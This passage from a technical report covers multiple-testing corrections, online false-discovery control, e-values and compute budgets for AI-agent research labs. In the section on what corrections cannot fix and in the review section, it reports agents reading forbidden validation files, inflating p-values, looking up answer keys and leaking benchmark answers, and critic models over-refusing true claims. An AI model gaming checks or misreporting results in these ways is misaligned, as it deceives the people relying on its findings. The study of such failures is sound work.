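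Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, note that Benjamini–Hochberg is valid when the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Comparisons that share a baseline are positively dependent, so the average share of false discoveries stays within the limit, though the share in a single search with an unlucky baseline can be much higher. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides each p-value threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, so it would accept only one of the ten changes.

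In the running example, with 1,000 ideas and eight runs per side, Bonferroni accepts one or two of the 50 real improvements and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts two or three. If the laboratory tolerates an FDR of 20%, Benjamini–Hochberg finds about 11 real improvements along with two or three useless changes. With 8,000 ideas and one run per side, both procedures usually accept nothing because the comparisons are too noisy.

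Family-wise control suits a short list of planned decisions. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself overnight and then attempts tasks in familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The researchers fixed the tasks, seeds, statistic and significance level of their main test before running it, and they planned the tests of later edits before those edits existed. The error rates of all the tests add up to 10.2%, which limits the chance of any false positive to that level even if the tests are related.

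### Tests that keep arriving

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg require the number of tests in advance, and Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg also need all the p-values before anyone makes a decision. An automated laboratory has neither, because its agents keep proposing ideas and build on each accepted change. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes the same difficulty for public databases, where researchers working independently at different times test an unknown number of hypotheses on shared data.

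*Online* methods decide on each test as it finishes. The simplest, *alpha-spending*, divides a total error allowance of 5% among all future tests. If each test's share is inversely proportional to the square of its position, the first test gets a threshold of 0.03, the tenth 0.0003 and the thousandth 0.00000003, so ideas that arrive late have almost no chance of passing.

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed letting discoveries pay for later tests. The laboratory starts with an error budget, called wealth. A failed test at threshold a costs a/(1 − a), and a successful one earns a fixed payment. With a starting wealth of 0.05 and a payment of 0.05, three tests might go as follows:

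1. The agent tests at 0.01 and gets a p-value of 0.20. The test fails and costs 0.0101, leaving 0.0399.
2. It tests at 0.01 again and gets 0.004. It accepts the change and earns 0.05, which raises its wealth to 0.0899.
3. It tests at 0.02 and gets 0.03. The test fails and costs 0.0204, leaving 0.0695.

The agent can choose the threshold for each test, so it can save its alpha-wealth, the remaining allowance for false positives, for ideas it considers promising. Each accepted change can safely add to this allowance because it lengthens the list of accepted changes, and a longer list can contain more false wins without raising their share. But an agent that keeps testing at 0.01 without a discovery runs out after about five tests.

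Foster and Stine's guarantee covers the *marginal* FDR, which is weaker than the FDR and is roughly the expected number of false wins divided by the expected number of wins. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two can differ greatly when results vary a lot between searches. Suppose half of all searches accept 100 changes, two of them useless, and the other half accept only one change, which is useless. The marginal FDR is about 3%, but the FDR, which is the average false share per search, is 51%.

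A later rule, LORD (levels based on recent discovery), by Javanmard and Montanari, controls the FDR itself when the p-values of useless changes are independent of the others. In the version that Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses, the threshold for test t is

αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries s)

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the starting wealth, and the weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … add up to 1. The weights fall quickly, from 0.054 to 0.012 and then 0.010, so a discovery raises the next threshold more than any later one. In Sargsyan's example, α = 0.05, W₀ = 0.005, and an agent tests five ways to improve a small classifier.

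| Test | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | accept |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | reject |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | accept |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | reject |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | reject |

The first threshold is 0.054 × 0.005. The discovery adds 0.054 × 0.045, or about 0.0024, to the second threshold, but only 0.012 × 0.045 to the third. A fixed 5% test would also have accepted the second change.

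Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 tests in which one idea in ten was real. A fixed 5% threshold detected 64% of the real effects with an FDR of 41%. LORD detected 29% with an FDR of 1.1%, far below its 5% target, so it lost more power than the target required.

Agents working in parallel create another difficulty, because these rules need the result of every earlier test before they set the next threshold. Zrnic (2019), in *Controlling false discoveries in large-scale experimentation*, handles this by assuming unfavourable outcomes for tests still in progress. The more tests overlap, the closer the thresholds come to Bonferroni's, so a team of 20 agents would lose statistical power by running tests in parallel. The rules also ignore the resources needed to collect data. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) extends them to choose the threshold and the sample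 size together, which matters when each observation is a training run.

### E-values and betting

An *e-value* is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 when a change has no effect. It measures evidence as the wealth of a bettor who starts with one dollar and repeatedly stakes part of it on the candidate beating the incumbent. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the bettor's average wealth never rises above a dollar.

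ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, used this idea to decide when a language-model agent should keep an edit to its own instructions. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, the bettor stakes half of the current wealth on the new version, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. After two wins, a loss and two more wins, it is

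1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.53

The agent keeps the edit if the wealth reaches 20, which is 1/0.05. That takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss.

The agent may check after every question and stop whenever it likes. If the edit is useless, each bet is fair, and no rule for when to stop can raise the average outcome of a fair game. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20 dollars. If this happened in more than one game in twenty, the average final wealth would exceed one dollar, which is impossible. A useless edit therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. (With repeated checks of an ordinary p-value, the error rate in the earlier example reached 15%.)

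The same bet works with pairs of training runs. A change that improves the score by σ beats the baseline in 76% of single-run pairs, so staking half the wealth on each pair typically brings it to 20 after about 21 pairs. A bet that also used the size of each gain would need fewer pairs. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) recommends the stake that makes wealth grow fastest when the effect is real. For this change that stake would be 52%, close to ZayxShawn's half. Staking everything would be a mistake because, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out, one loss could permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

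A laboratory can convert ordinary p-values into e-values, but the conversion loses evidence. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

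One study applied an e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg to systems that use language models to find patterns in another model's behaviour. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. The correction lowered the false discovery rate to around its 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

### From one candidate to a stream

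ZayxShawn's 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so the 7,600 useless ideas in the running example could still produce up to 380 false wins. Hu and Tang add that the limit holds only for one fixed candidate on fresh questions. If an agent writes four useless versions and tests only the best-looking one, using the same questions it used to choose that version, the chance of a false win could be as high as 19%, which is the chance that at least one of four independent 5% tests passes.

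ZayxShawn found an online FDR correction so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement available. In tests with small models, the simple betting rule accepted only that improvement, while 30–42% of the edits kept by a rule that accepted any gain were false discoveries.

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, provide a correction for streams, called e-LOND. If Rₜ₋₁ is the number of changes accepted so far, the laboratory accepts candidate t when its e-value is at least

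1 / (α × γₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1))

where the weights γ are again fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. Suppose a laboratory plans 1,000 tests, gives each a weight of 1/1,000 and sets α at 0.05. The first change needs an e-value of 20,000, which takes 25 straight wins with half stakes. After nine accepted changes, the requirement falls to 2,000.

e-LOND controls the FDR even when the tests are not independent, which is useful when agents share baselines and validation data. If the laboratory accepts a useless candidate t, the final list has at least Rₜ₋₁ + 1 entries, so the candidate adds at most 1/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1) to the share of false discoveries. It is accepted only if its e-value times α × γₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1) is at least 1, so it adds at most α × γₜ times its e-value. A useless candidate's e-value averages at most 1, so the candidate adds at most α × γₜ on average, and the sum over all candidates is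 at most α.

e-LOND is conservative because its weights follow a schedule set in advance. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, developed two alternatives, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, that adjust the thresholds according to how much of the error budget remains. They require each useless candidate's e-value to average at most 1 whatever decisions came before it. Xu and colleagues, who mention language-model agents that generate their own hypotheses, improved e-LOND itself. Their versions accept everything the original accepts and sometimes more.

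### Evidence-Gated Research

Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, combined these tools into a procedure for replacing an incumbent model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent searches freely, using exploratory data, and then freezes one challenger.
2. It compares the challenger with the incumbent on separate decision data, in every *environment* (test condition) that the laboratory declared in advance. In each one, it bets that the challenger wins by more than a set margin.
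3. It takes the smallest of the resulting e-values as the evidence for the challenger.
4. It adopts the challenger only if that e-value meets the e-LOND threshold.

Taking the smallest e-value is safe even if the environments are related. If the challenger fails to improve by the margin in some environment, that environment's e-value averages at most 1, and the smallest e-value cannot exceed it. A challenger that the agent changes in any way after seeing decision data counts as a new candidate and needs fresh evidence.

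Guo tested the procedure in a simulated search with a development and an audit environment. One adjustable setting improved the score in both, while another raised the development score and lowered the audit score. In each of 20 steps, the search tried 16 variants of the incumbent, and any adopted variant became the next incumbent. Guo ran 5,000 such searches per method and counted an adoption as false unless the variant improved by the margin in both environments.

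| Rule for adopting a challenger | False adoptions (FDR) | Power | Final audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, development data only | 62.4% | 0.91 | 0.493 |
| e-LOND, development data only | 62.1% | 0.46 | 0.489 |
| Average gain, both environments | 3.4% | 0.87 | 0.705 |
| e-LOND, both environments, fixed amount of data | none seen | 0.19 | 0.641 |
| Evidence-Gated Research, one environment at a time | none seen | 0.20 | 0.642 |
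| Evidence-Gated Research, reusing the saved data budget | none seen | 0.25 | 0.657 |

When e-LOND used only development data, it correctly limited false claims about the development score, but 62% of its adoptions still did not meet the real goal. The gated versions made no false adoptions in 5,000 searches, so the true chance of a false adoption in a search is probably below 0.06%. They also missed most of the real improvements. Their power was about 0.2 to 0.25, compared with 0.46 for e-LOND on development data.

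The plain average over both environments allowed a few false adoptions but produced the best final model. In this simulation, testing in the right environments mattered much more than the online threshold, and the strict threshold slowed the search too much to justify its extra protection against false adoptions. The threshold becomes more important in a long search. When Guo removed the threshold and tested 500 challengers, none of them real improvements, 99.9% of searches adopted at least one.

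The choice of online rule also affects power. Guo applied four rules to the same e-values, in streams of 500 candidates of which 5% were real improvements. e-LOND detected 62% of the real improvements, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON about 89%, and a family-wise rule 42%. All four had an FDR below 0.1%.

A separate experiment shows why the agent must freeze the challenger before seeing the decision data. Guo created 64 useless variants and chose the one that looked best on the decision data. When Guo tested that variant on the same data, it passed an e-value threshold of 20 in 3.8% of trials, compared with 0.05% for a challenger frozen beforehand. Testing the chosen variant on fresh data instead lowered the rate to 0.06%.

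All of these tests were synthetic or small. The real-data experiments used 1,797 images of handwritten digits and simple classifiers, and the largest experiment used 40,000 artificial examples. Guo did not test the method on language-model training or on a search run by AI agents, and did not measure how much computing time it would add.

### What corrections cannot fix

A correction accounts only for the tests that are logged. If an agent tries ten settings and logs only the best one, every method above treats the result as a single test. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that when there was no real effect, agents still reported a p-value below 0.05 in nearly every data analysis. Replaying the agents' analyses many times to correct for their searching brought the error rate back to between 4% and 6%. The median correction multiplied the reported p-value by 19, as Bonferroni would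 for 19 tests.

Software can enforce some of this bookkeeping. Sargsyan built a system in which an agent can test a hypothesis only through a function that also updates the error budget. Sargsyan also tested whether agents would read validation data they were supposed to leave alone. When their instructions rewarded only validation accuracy and told them to use any data they could find, all the working programs they wrote read the validation file. When the operating system removed the file from the environment where the code ran, none of the programs could read it. The system cannot detect when an agent picks a baseline so weak that almost any change looks like an improvement.

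Corrections also fail when a laboratory counts related results as independent. Sargsyan compared two equally good models using cross-validation, which trains and tests repeatedly on overlapping parts of one data set. At the 5% level, a test that treated these parts as independent wrongly found a difference 37% of the time, while a valid test on separate data did so 4.9% of the time. In Guo's simulation of strongly related observations, a useless challenger passed 73% of the time when each observation counted as a separate bet and 1.3% when each related group counted as one.

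This matters for model training because one trained model's scores on thousands of test questions all depend on the same training seed. Betting on each question can show that this model is better than another, but not that its training recipe is better. To test the recipe, the laboratory needs a new pair of training runs for each bet.

### Can replication replace correction?

A laboratory that will replicate every win before using it has a good reason to skip formal correction at the screening stage. In the running example, an uncorrected 5% test with eight runs per side accepts 32 real improvements and 48 useless changes. If the laboratory retests all 80 once, with eight fresh runs per side and the same threshold, about 20 real improvements and two useless changes remain, so only about a tenth of the final list is false. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would have kept only two or three real improvements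 from the original runs, though it would have avoided the retest's 1,280 training runs.

The argument holds only if the retest is a single planned attempt made before other agents build on the change. If agents may retry until a change passes, the retests become another stream that needs correction. The retest must also be large enough to reject changes that scored well by luck. In the second-seed check that Gao and colleagues use, a change that gains more than 2σ passes immediately, and one with a smaller gain passes if both runs beat the incumbent's stored score. If that stored score equals the incumbent's true average, a useless change has a 2% chance of passing immediately and a 24% chance of passing on the rerun, or about one in four overall.

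## What does it cost to verify an apparent improvement?

To confirm that a change improves the score by one σ, a laboratory needs about 13 fresh training runs each of the candidate and the incumbent. That number rises slowly with the number of ideas tested and steeply as the gains shrink, so verification late in a search can use more compute than the search itself.

### How many runs does a test need?

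Suppose the laboratory runs each program k times, so the measured gain has a standard error of σ√(2/k). It accepts any gain above z_α standard errors, the height that a useless change exceeds with probability α. For a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.645. The measured gains of a real improvement centre on its true gain, δ. If 80% of them are to pass, the threshold must lie 0.84 standard errors below δ, and this second distance is z_power. Together the two distances cover the whole gap between zero and δ:

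(z_α + z_power) × σ√(2/k) = δ

Solving for k gives the number of runs per side:

k = 2(z_α + z_power)²(σ/δ)²

For a gain of one σ, k is 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)², or 12.4, which rounds up to 13 runs per side. If the laboratory applies a Bonferroni correction for 8,000 tests, z_α rises to 4.37 and k to 55. The table gives the runs per side for 80% power.

| True gain | One planned test at 5% | Bonferroni, 100 tests | Bonferroni, 8,000 tests |
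|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| σ | 13 | 35 | 55 |
| σ/2 | 50 | 137 | 218 |
| σ/4 | 198 | 547 | 869 |

Correcting for 8,000 tests multiplies the compute needed to verify an improvement by 4.4, and halving the size of the improvement multiplies it by four. A laboratory whose agents have used up the large improvements therefore needs more compute for verification than one whose agents propose more ideas.

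Verification takes fewer new runs if the laboratory has already run the incumbent many times since it won. The noise in the incumbent's average score then almost vanishes, the factor of 2 drops out of the formula, and seven runs of the candidate can replace the 26 runs otherwise needed across both methods. The run that made the incumbent win doesn't count towards its average, because selection inflated that run's score.

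The formula also needs a value for δ, and the measured gain is a bad choice. In the one-run plan, a real improvement with a true gain of σ has an average measured gain of 3.1σ when it passes the test. A laboratory that used 3.1σ for δ would conclude that two runs per side were enough, but with two runs per side the test would detect the improvement only 26% of the time. A safer choice for δ is the smallest gain the laboratory would care about.

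The accepted changes that Gao and colleagues published for Karpathy's task show how quickly the number of runs needed for confirmation rises as gains shrink. Their agents accepted seven improvements in 75 experiments. The first two, halving the batch size and widening the model, lowered the loss by 0.0090 and 0.0036. If σ is 0.0010, the higher of their two estimates, one run per side is enough to confirm either. The three smallest gains were 0.0006, 0.0005 and 0.0004, and confirming them separately would take about 40, 45 and 70 runs per side, or 310 runs in all. That is about four times as many runs as the whole search used, for 9% of the total progress. With their lower estimate of σ, 0.0007, it would still take about twice as many.

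Testing the three small changes together takes far less compute. If their gains are additive, the combined gain is 1.5σ, and six runs per side would be enough to confirm it. The laboratory would not learn which of the three helped, but it may not need to know.

For an effect of the same size, testing whether two changes help each other takes four times as many runs in total as testing one change. The researcher has to train four versions of the program (with both changes, with each alone and with neither), and all four scores add noise to the result. Zanolini and Le calculate that measuring an interaction worth 1% of the score on their task would take about 132 runs.

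### Acceptance rules in use

Prime Intellect accepts a speedrun record if the average loss of eight runs is below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28. That margin is about 3.1 standard errors, so a recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, the same rate a Bonferroni correction for 50 claims would set. The target is a fixed number, so only the candidate's runs add noise, but a recipe still needs a true loss about 1.4 single-run standard deviations below the target to pass 80% of the time. The starting recipe needs 3,290 steps to meet this bar, while the public leaderboard accepts it at 3,250.

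The eight seeds never change, so an agent that resubmits the same recipe gets nearly the same scores and can't retry until it gets lucky. A series of small edits could still fit a recipe to those eight seeds. A laboratory could measure this effect by running the final record-holding recipe on eight new seeds.

Gao and colleagues use much less compute per candidate with their second-seed check, which accepts a gain above 2σ immediately and a smaller gain only if a second run also beats the incumbent. Their system never retrains the incumbent for the comparison. In their published list, each recorded gain equals the difference between one stored score and the next, so the system compares every challenger with the incumbent's original winning score.

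The error rate of this rule depends on how lucky that stored score was.

| Incumbent's stored score | Useless changes accepted | Real gains of σ accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run, not selected for being high | 34% | 65% |
| Exactly its true average | 26% | 73% |
| Lucky by σ | 3% | 26% |
| Lucky by 2σ | under 0.1% | 3% |

In the first row, a useless candidate's two scores and the incumbent's one score are equally likely to be the lowest of the three, so both candidate runs beat the incumbent one time in three. Immediate acceptances above 2σ add about one percentage point. The lower rows show lock-in again. As luck builds up in the incumbent's stored score, the rule goes from accepting a third of useless changes to rejecting nearly all real ones, with the same margin throughout. Re-running each new incumbent would keep the rule near the second row.

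The system estimates σ from its own second runs, so it needs no separate calibration. It starts using the estimate after three pairs of runs and freezes it after five. With five pairs, the true σ could be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so a nominal 2σ margin could be 0.8 to 3.2 times the true σ.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* describes a rule that credits improvements using only runs made after the search ends. The program re-runs the best few candidates on fresh seeds and credits a winner only if its new average beats the baseline's by 2σ. With five runs on each side, that margin is 3.2 standard errors, so a useless change almost never passes. A real gain of σ passes only 6% of the time, and more runs lower that chance further because the gain is smaller than the margin. The rule suited the study's spacecraft rendezvous task, where the gain was about 15σ. It would reject nearly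 everything in a search whose remaining gains are below 2σ.

The same program discards a re-run if its training loss is more than twice that of the original run, in case a busy machine slowed it down. This filter could also remove the seeds on which an unstable recipe fails, and so raise the recipe's average. A safer rule would discard a run only if the machine's records show a fault.

The next table compares the rules, assuming that σ is known.

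| Rule | Training runs per candidate | Useless changes accepted | Real gains of σ accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain, one run per side | 2 | 50% | 76% |
| Gao and colleagues, incumbent scored by one ordinary run | 1 or 2 | 34% | 65% |
| 5% test, eight runs per side | 16 | 5% | 64% |
| 5% test, 13 runs per side | 26 | 5% | 82% |
| Prime Intellect, eight runs against a fixed target | 8 | 0.1% | 40% |
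| 2σ margin, five runs per side | 10 | 0.1% | 6% |

### Comparing programs on the same seeds

Training both recipes on a shared seed, as some of Prime Intellect's agents did, multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two recipes' scores. At a correlation of 0.5, confirming a gain of σ takes 7 runs per side instead of 13, and at 0.9 it takes 2. For a gain of σ/4, the number falls from 198 to 99 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 20 at 0.9.

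The saving is smaller if one program is noisier than the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of a simulated economy, gives the general result. Pairing multiplies the standard error by

√(1 − 2rσ₁σ₀/(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the two programs' standard deviations. If r is 0.9 and the candidate is twice as noisy as the baseline, pairing saves 72% of the runs instead of 90%. For the quietest and noisiest recipes in Zanolini and Le's follow-up, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.112, it would save only 18%.

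Pairing works only if the two programs share their random choices. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends seeding every source of randomness separately, including the data split, and drawing new seeds for each pair, with both programs in the pair using the same ones. A new learning rate leaves the initial weights and the data order the same. A wider layer needs different initial weights even with the same seeds, so only the data order still matches, and r will probably be lower.

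Pairing runs by seed cancels little of the variance if hardware noise is large. In Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, the seed explained at most a tenth of the variance, so pairing would save no more than about a tenth of the runs.

With very few pairs, pairing can increase the gain needed to pass the test. A paired test estimates the noise from k differences, while an ordinary test estimates it from 2k scores, so the paired test needs a stricter threshold. With three runs per side, the threshold for a 5% test rises from 2.13 to 2.92 standard errors, and pairing lowers the required gain only if the correlation r between paired scores is above 0.47. With eight runs per side, r only has to exceed 0.14.

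Shared seeds also reduce lock-in, because if the incumbent won on a lucky seed, a candidate trained on that seed gets, on average, a fraction r of the same luck.

### Can reading replace re-running?

Language-model reviews are much cheaper than training runs. Maier reports that the agents' own journal in the 936-agent study handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the 26 five-minute runs needed to confirm a gain of σ on Karpathy's task cost $6.50, about as much as 170 reviews.

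Reviews based only on the text gave almost no evidence of whether a draft was broken. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor who gave a draft a 50% chance of being broken should raise that to only 52% after reading the objection. The corrected versions disclosed their limitations, but the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

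The criticisms became useful when a guest editor tested them with scripts. Of the 156 major ones, 77 overturned a paper's headline conclusion, while the other 79 had sounded serious but did not change it. The scripts reused saved data, so they took far less compute than new training runs.

Reading the code can also expose a false improvement. When the journal's referees were unavailable, its agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a mismatch with the paper's claims in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning prompted a fourth agent to audit a paper it had submitted. Benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and the agent withdrew the paper after removing them cut the accuracy from 91.7%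 to 64.6%.

Automated review is also improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often language models find errors planted in economics papers. The first reasoning models found about 30% in early 2025. The best models found about 83% in February 2026, and one model found 99% in July 2026. Over the past year, the lowest price of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90. The 99% figure is for papers with a single planted error, and the models found a smaller share when a paper contained several. Their confidence scores were also too unreliable to show when a person should check the result.

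Even a perfect reviewer could not tell from a paper that a gain came from a lucky random seed, because the reported numbers would be correct and consistent. A reviewer can notice that a claim rests on one run, or ask how many other changes the agent tried, but only new runs can show whether the gain is real. It makes sense for a laboratory to use inexpensive reviews to find bugs and leaks first, then use training runs to test the remaining candidates.

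Adding more critics does not guarantee better decisions. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested pipelines in which language models check scientific claims, using five models and three kinds of claim. The pipelines made the models fail to accept many more true claims, because the models answered "Uncertain" instead of risking a mistake. In many conditions they accepted nothing, which left the false discovery rate undefined. The usual convention counts the rate as zero when nothing is accepted, which would have given those pipelines a perfect score, so a laboratory also has to measure how many real improvements its checkers accept. GPT-5.4 instead approved nearly every claim, and 75% of its approvals were false. Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate for all five models.

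Fixed software checks avoid this kind of drift. *OmniScientist* (2026) uses short Python tests that an agent must pass before it can finish a stage of its project. Over 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, an agent had run many analyses and its draft treated a non-significant one as a finding. Only one rejection concerned a number with no traceable source. Checks like these use almost no compute, but they can catch only the mistakes that their programmers anticipated.

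To re-run an experiment, people outside the laboratory also need its code and records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 AI-scientist systems, found that 83% released their code but only 38% released something others could re-run.

### Who pays for verification?

An agent that submits a lucky result does little of the work of checking it. If the laboratory also rewards accepted changes with credit or more compute, the agent gains by submitting as many noisy candidates as it can. Zanolini and Le studied this problem in public contests where any person or AI agent can submit changes under any number of identities.

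They showed how easily someone can win money by luck in such a contest. At $100 for each 0.001 of measured improvement, the contest would have paid $8,480 for the eight wins of their program with one renamed variable. They also proved that any payment rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back will sometimes pay for luck, because noise can give a useless change any set of scores that a real improvement could get.

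Their remedy has two parts. The contest measures an accepted change again on fresh runs and pays only for the gain on those, which removes the winner's curse from the payment. It also charges a fee for every submission, equal to the average amount that luck alone would earn. If p is the chance that a useless change passes the acceptance test, λ the price per unit of gain and s the standard error of the fresh measurement, that fee is

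p × λ × s/√(2π)

The last factor comes from averaging the fresh measurement over a bell curve centred on zero, with negative results paying nothing.

In a simulated contest with a $20,000 budget, each candidate and the incumbent got three runs. A change had to beat the incumbent by one standard error, so a useless change passed 16% of the time. One participant submitted 100 copies of the incumbent alongside 40 honest candidates.

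| Payment rule | Average profit from 100 useless submissions |
|---|---|
| Pay for the gain on the runs that decided acceptance | $16,707 |
| Pay for the gain on fresh runs | $6,172 |
| Pay on fresh runs and charge $61.78 per submission | about zero |

Without the fresh runs, the fee would have to be $236 to have the same effect. Honest participants pay the fee too. Each submitted two candidates, paid $124 in fees and received $1,005 on average. A fee about twice as large also removes the profit from splitting one improvement into several small ones for more chances to get lucky.

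A laboratory could charge its agents in the same way, using compute credits instead of dollars. Suppose an agent receives credits for each accepted change equal to the gain measured on a fresh set of runs as large as the first, with negative gains counted as zero. In the running example, useless ideas would collect 72% of the credits with one run per side and 23% with eight. A fee per idea of 0.028σ in the first case, or 0.01σ in the second, would cancel the credits that a useless idea earns on average by luck. With one run per side, though, the fee would also take about three quarters of what an average idea earns, so agents might stop proposing ideas that are unlikely to succeed, even when a few of them would be valuable.

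The scheme is vulnerable because participants control how noisy their own programs are. The contest has to base the fee on a maximum noise level fixed in advance, but its rules don't stop submissions from exceeding that level. In the simulation, useless candidates with twice the planned noise earned $10,036 despite the fee. Zanolini and Le's noisiest recipe had three times the planned noise. A fee high enough to cover that much noise would be about $422, and an honest participant's two fees would then take 84% of its average pay.

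## How should compute be divided between screening and confirmation?

Confirming a gain of one σ takes about 13 fresh runs of each program, so a laboratory with thousands of ideas can confirm only some of them. To choose which, it needs noisier runs that use less compute. A *two-stage design* first runs every idea a few times and keeps those that pass a lenient threshold. It then tests the remaining ideas against a strict threshold, using only fresh runs.

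### The budget equation

Suppose a laboratory screens N ideas with k₁ runs per side and lets them pass at significance level α₁. Each survivor then gets k₂ fresh runs per side. If p is the base rate and power₁ is the chance that a real improvement passes the screen, the design uses

B = 2k₁N + 2k₂N × (p × power₁ + (1 − p) × α₁)

training runs. The first term is the cost of screening, the second is the cost of confirmation, and the bracket is the share of ideas that survive. With B fixed, the laboratory can raise N, k₁, α₁ or k₂ only by lowering another. The final threshold, α₂, uses no runs itself, but a stricter one rejects more real improvements unless k₂ rises too.

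In the running example, suppose the laboratory screens with one run per side at a 20% threshold and confirms with eight runs per side at 1%. Real improvements pass the screen 45% of the time and useless ideas 20% of the time, so about 21% of all ideas go on to confirmation. Each idea uses two screening runs and, on average, 3.4 confirmation runs, so the budget covers about 2,960 ideas. The screen passes 66 of the 148 real improvements and 563 of the 2,816 useless ideas. Of the ideas that pass, confirmation accepts 37% of the real improvements and 1% of the useless ones.

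| Plan for 16,000 runs | Ideas tested | Real wins | False wins | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per side at 20%, then eight at 1% | 2,960 | 25 | 6 | 19% |
| Eight runs per side at 1% | 1,000 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| One run per side at 1% | 8,000 | 21 | 76 | 78% |

The two-stage plan finds more real improvements and fewer false ones than the other plans. A one-run test at the 1% level has to reject nearly all the useless ideas in one noisy comparison, so it also rejects 95% of the real improvements. The two-stage plan's lenient screen removes four fifths of the useless ideas and keeps almost half of the real improvements.

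The exact screening threshold matters little. With the other settings unchanged, a 5% threshold gives 18 real wins, 10% gives 22, 20% gives 25, 30% gives 24 and 50% gives 22. The survivors need fresh baseline runs, because reusing an unlucky baseline score from the screen would favour them a second time.

Nearly nine in ten survivors are useless, so the laboratory can save runs by dropping the worst of them early. Suppose it checks each survivor after two fresh runs per side and drops it if the measured gain is zero or less. This removes half of the useless survivors and 16% of the real ones, and saves about a third of the confirmation runs. The chance that a real survivor passes falls only from 37% to 35%. If the laboratory spends the saved runs on more ideas, it ends with 30 real wins and 7 false ones. Stopping early to reject a change cannot create false positives, unlike stopping early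 to accept one. Guo similarly saves evidence by testing a challenger in the next environment only after it has passed the previous one.

### How the best split changes

The best design depends on the base rate and on δ/σ, the ratio of the true gain to the noise. The table shows approximately the best designs for 16,000 runs when the screening threshold is 10% and the laboratory wants at most a tenth of its accepted changes to be false.

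| Conditions | Ideas | Screening runs per side | Confirmation runs per side | Final threshold | Real wins | Share of runs spent on screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea in 20 gains σ | 1,970 | 2 | 18 | 1.9% | 31 | 49% |
| One in 100 gains σ | 1,350 | 3 | 28 | 0.5% | 6 | 51% |
| One in 5 gains σ | 3,380 | 1 | 10 | 6% | 143 | 42% |
| One in 20 gains 2σ | 4,960 | 1 | 5 | 2.9% | 123 | 62% |
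| One in 20 gains σ/2 | 490 | 8 | 72 | 1.9% | 8 | 49% |

Halving δ/σ quadruples the runs needed at both stages, so the laboratory can test only a quarter as many ideas and finds a quarter as many real improvements. A lower base rate means more useless ideas for each real one, so the final threshold has to be stricter, and each confirmation then needs more runs.

A laboratory does not know its base rate in advance. If it used the design in the first row when only one idea in 100 helped, it would accept about seven real improvements and four useless changes, so 37% of its wins would be false. It could notice the mistake because only about 5% of survivors would pass confirmation, compared with 15% if one idea in 20 helped. A low pass rate could also mean that the real gains are smaller than the laboratory assumed. Either way, it needs more runs per confirmation.

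### What geneticists learned about pooling the two stages

Geneticists faced this problem when they began to search the whole genome for variants linked to disease. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) credits Satagopan and colleagues with introducing the two-stage design in 2002. Researchers measure between 300,000 and a million genetic markers in some participants, then use a custom test to measure only the most promising markers in the rest.

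According to *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs*, a two-stage design saves money even when each measurement costs much more in the second stage. The best design depends on the size of the genetic effect, the frequency of the variant, the share of participants in the first stage, the share of markers that advance to the second, and the ratio of the two stages' costs per measurement. All of these except the variant's frequency have counterparts in the budget equation.

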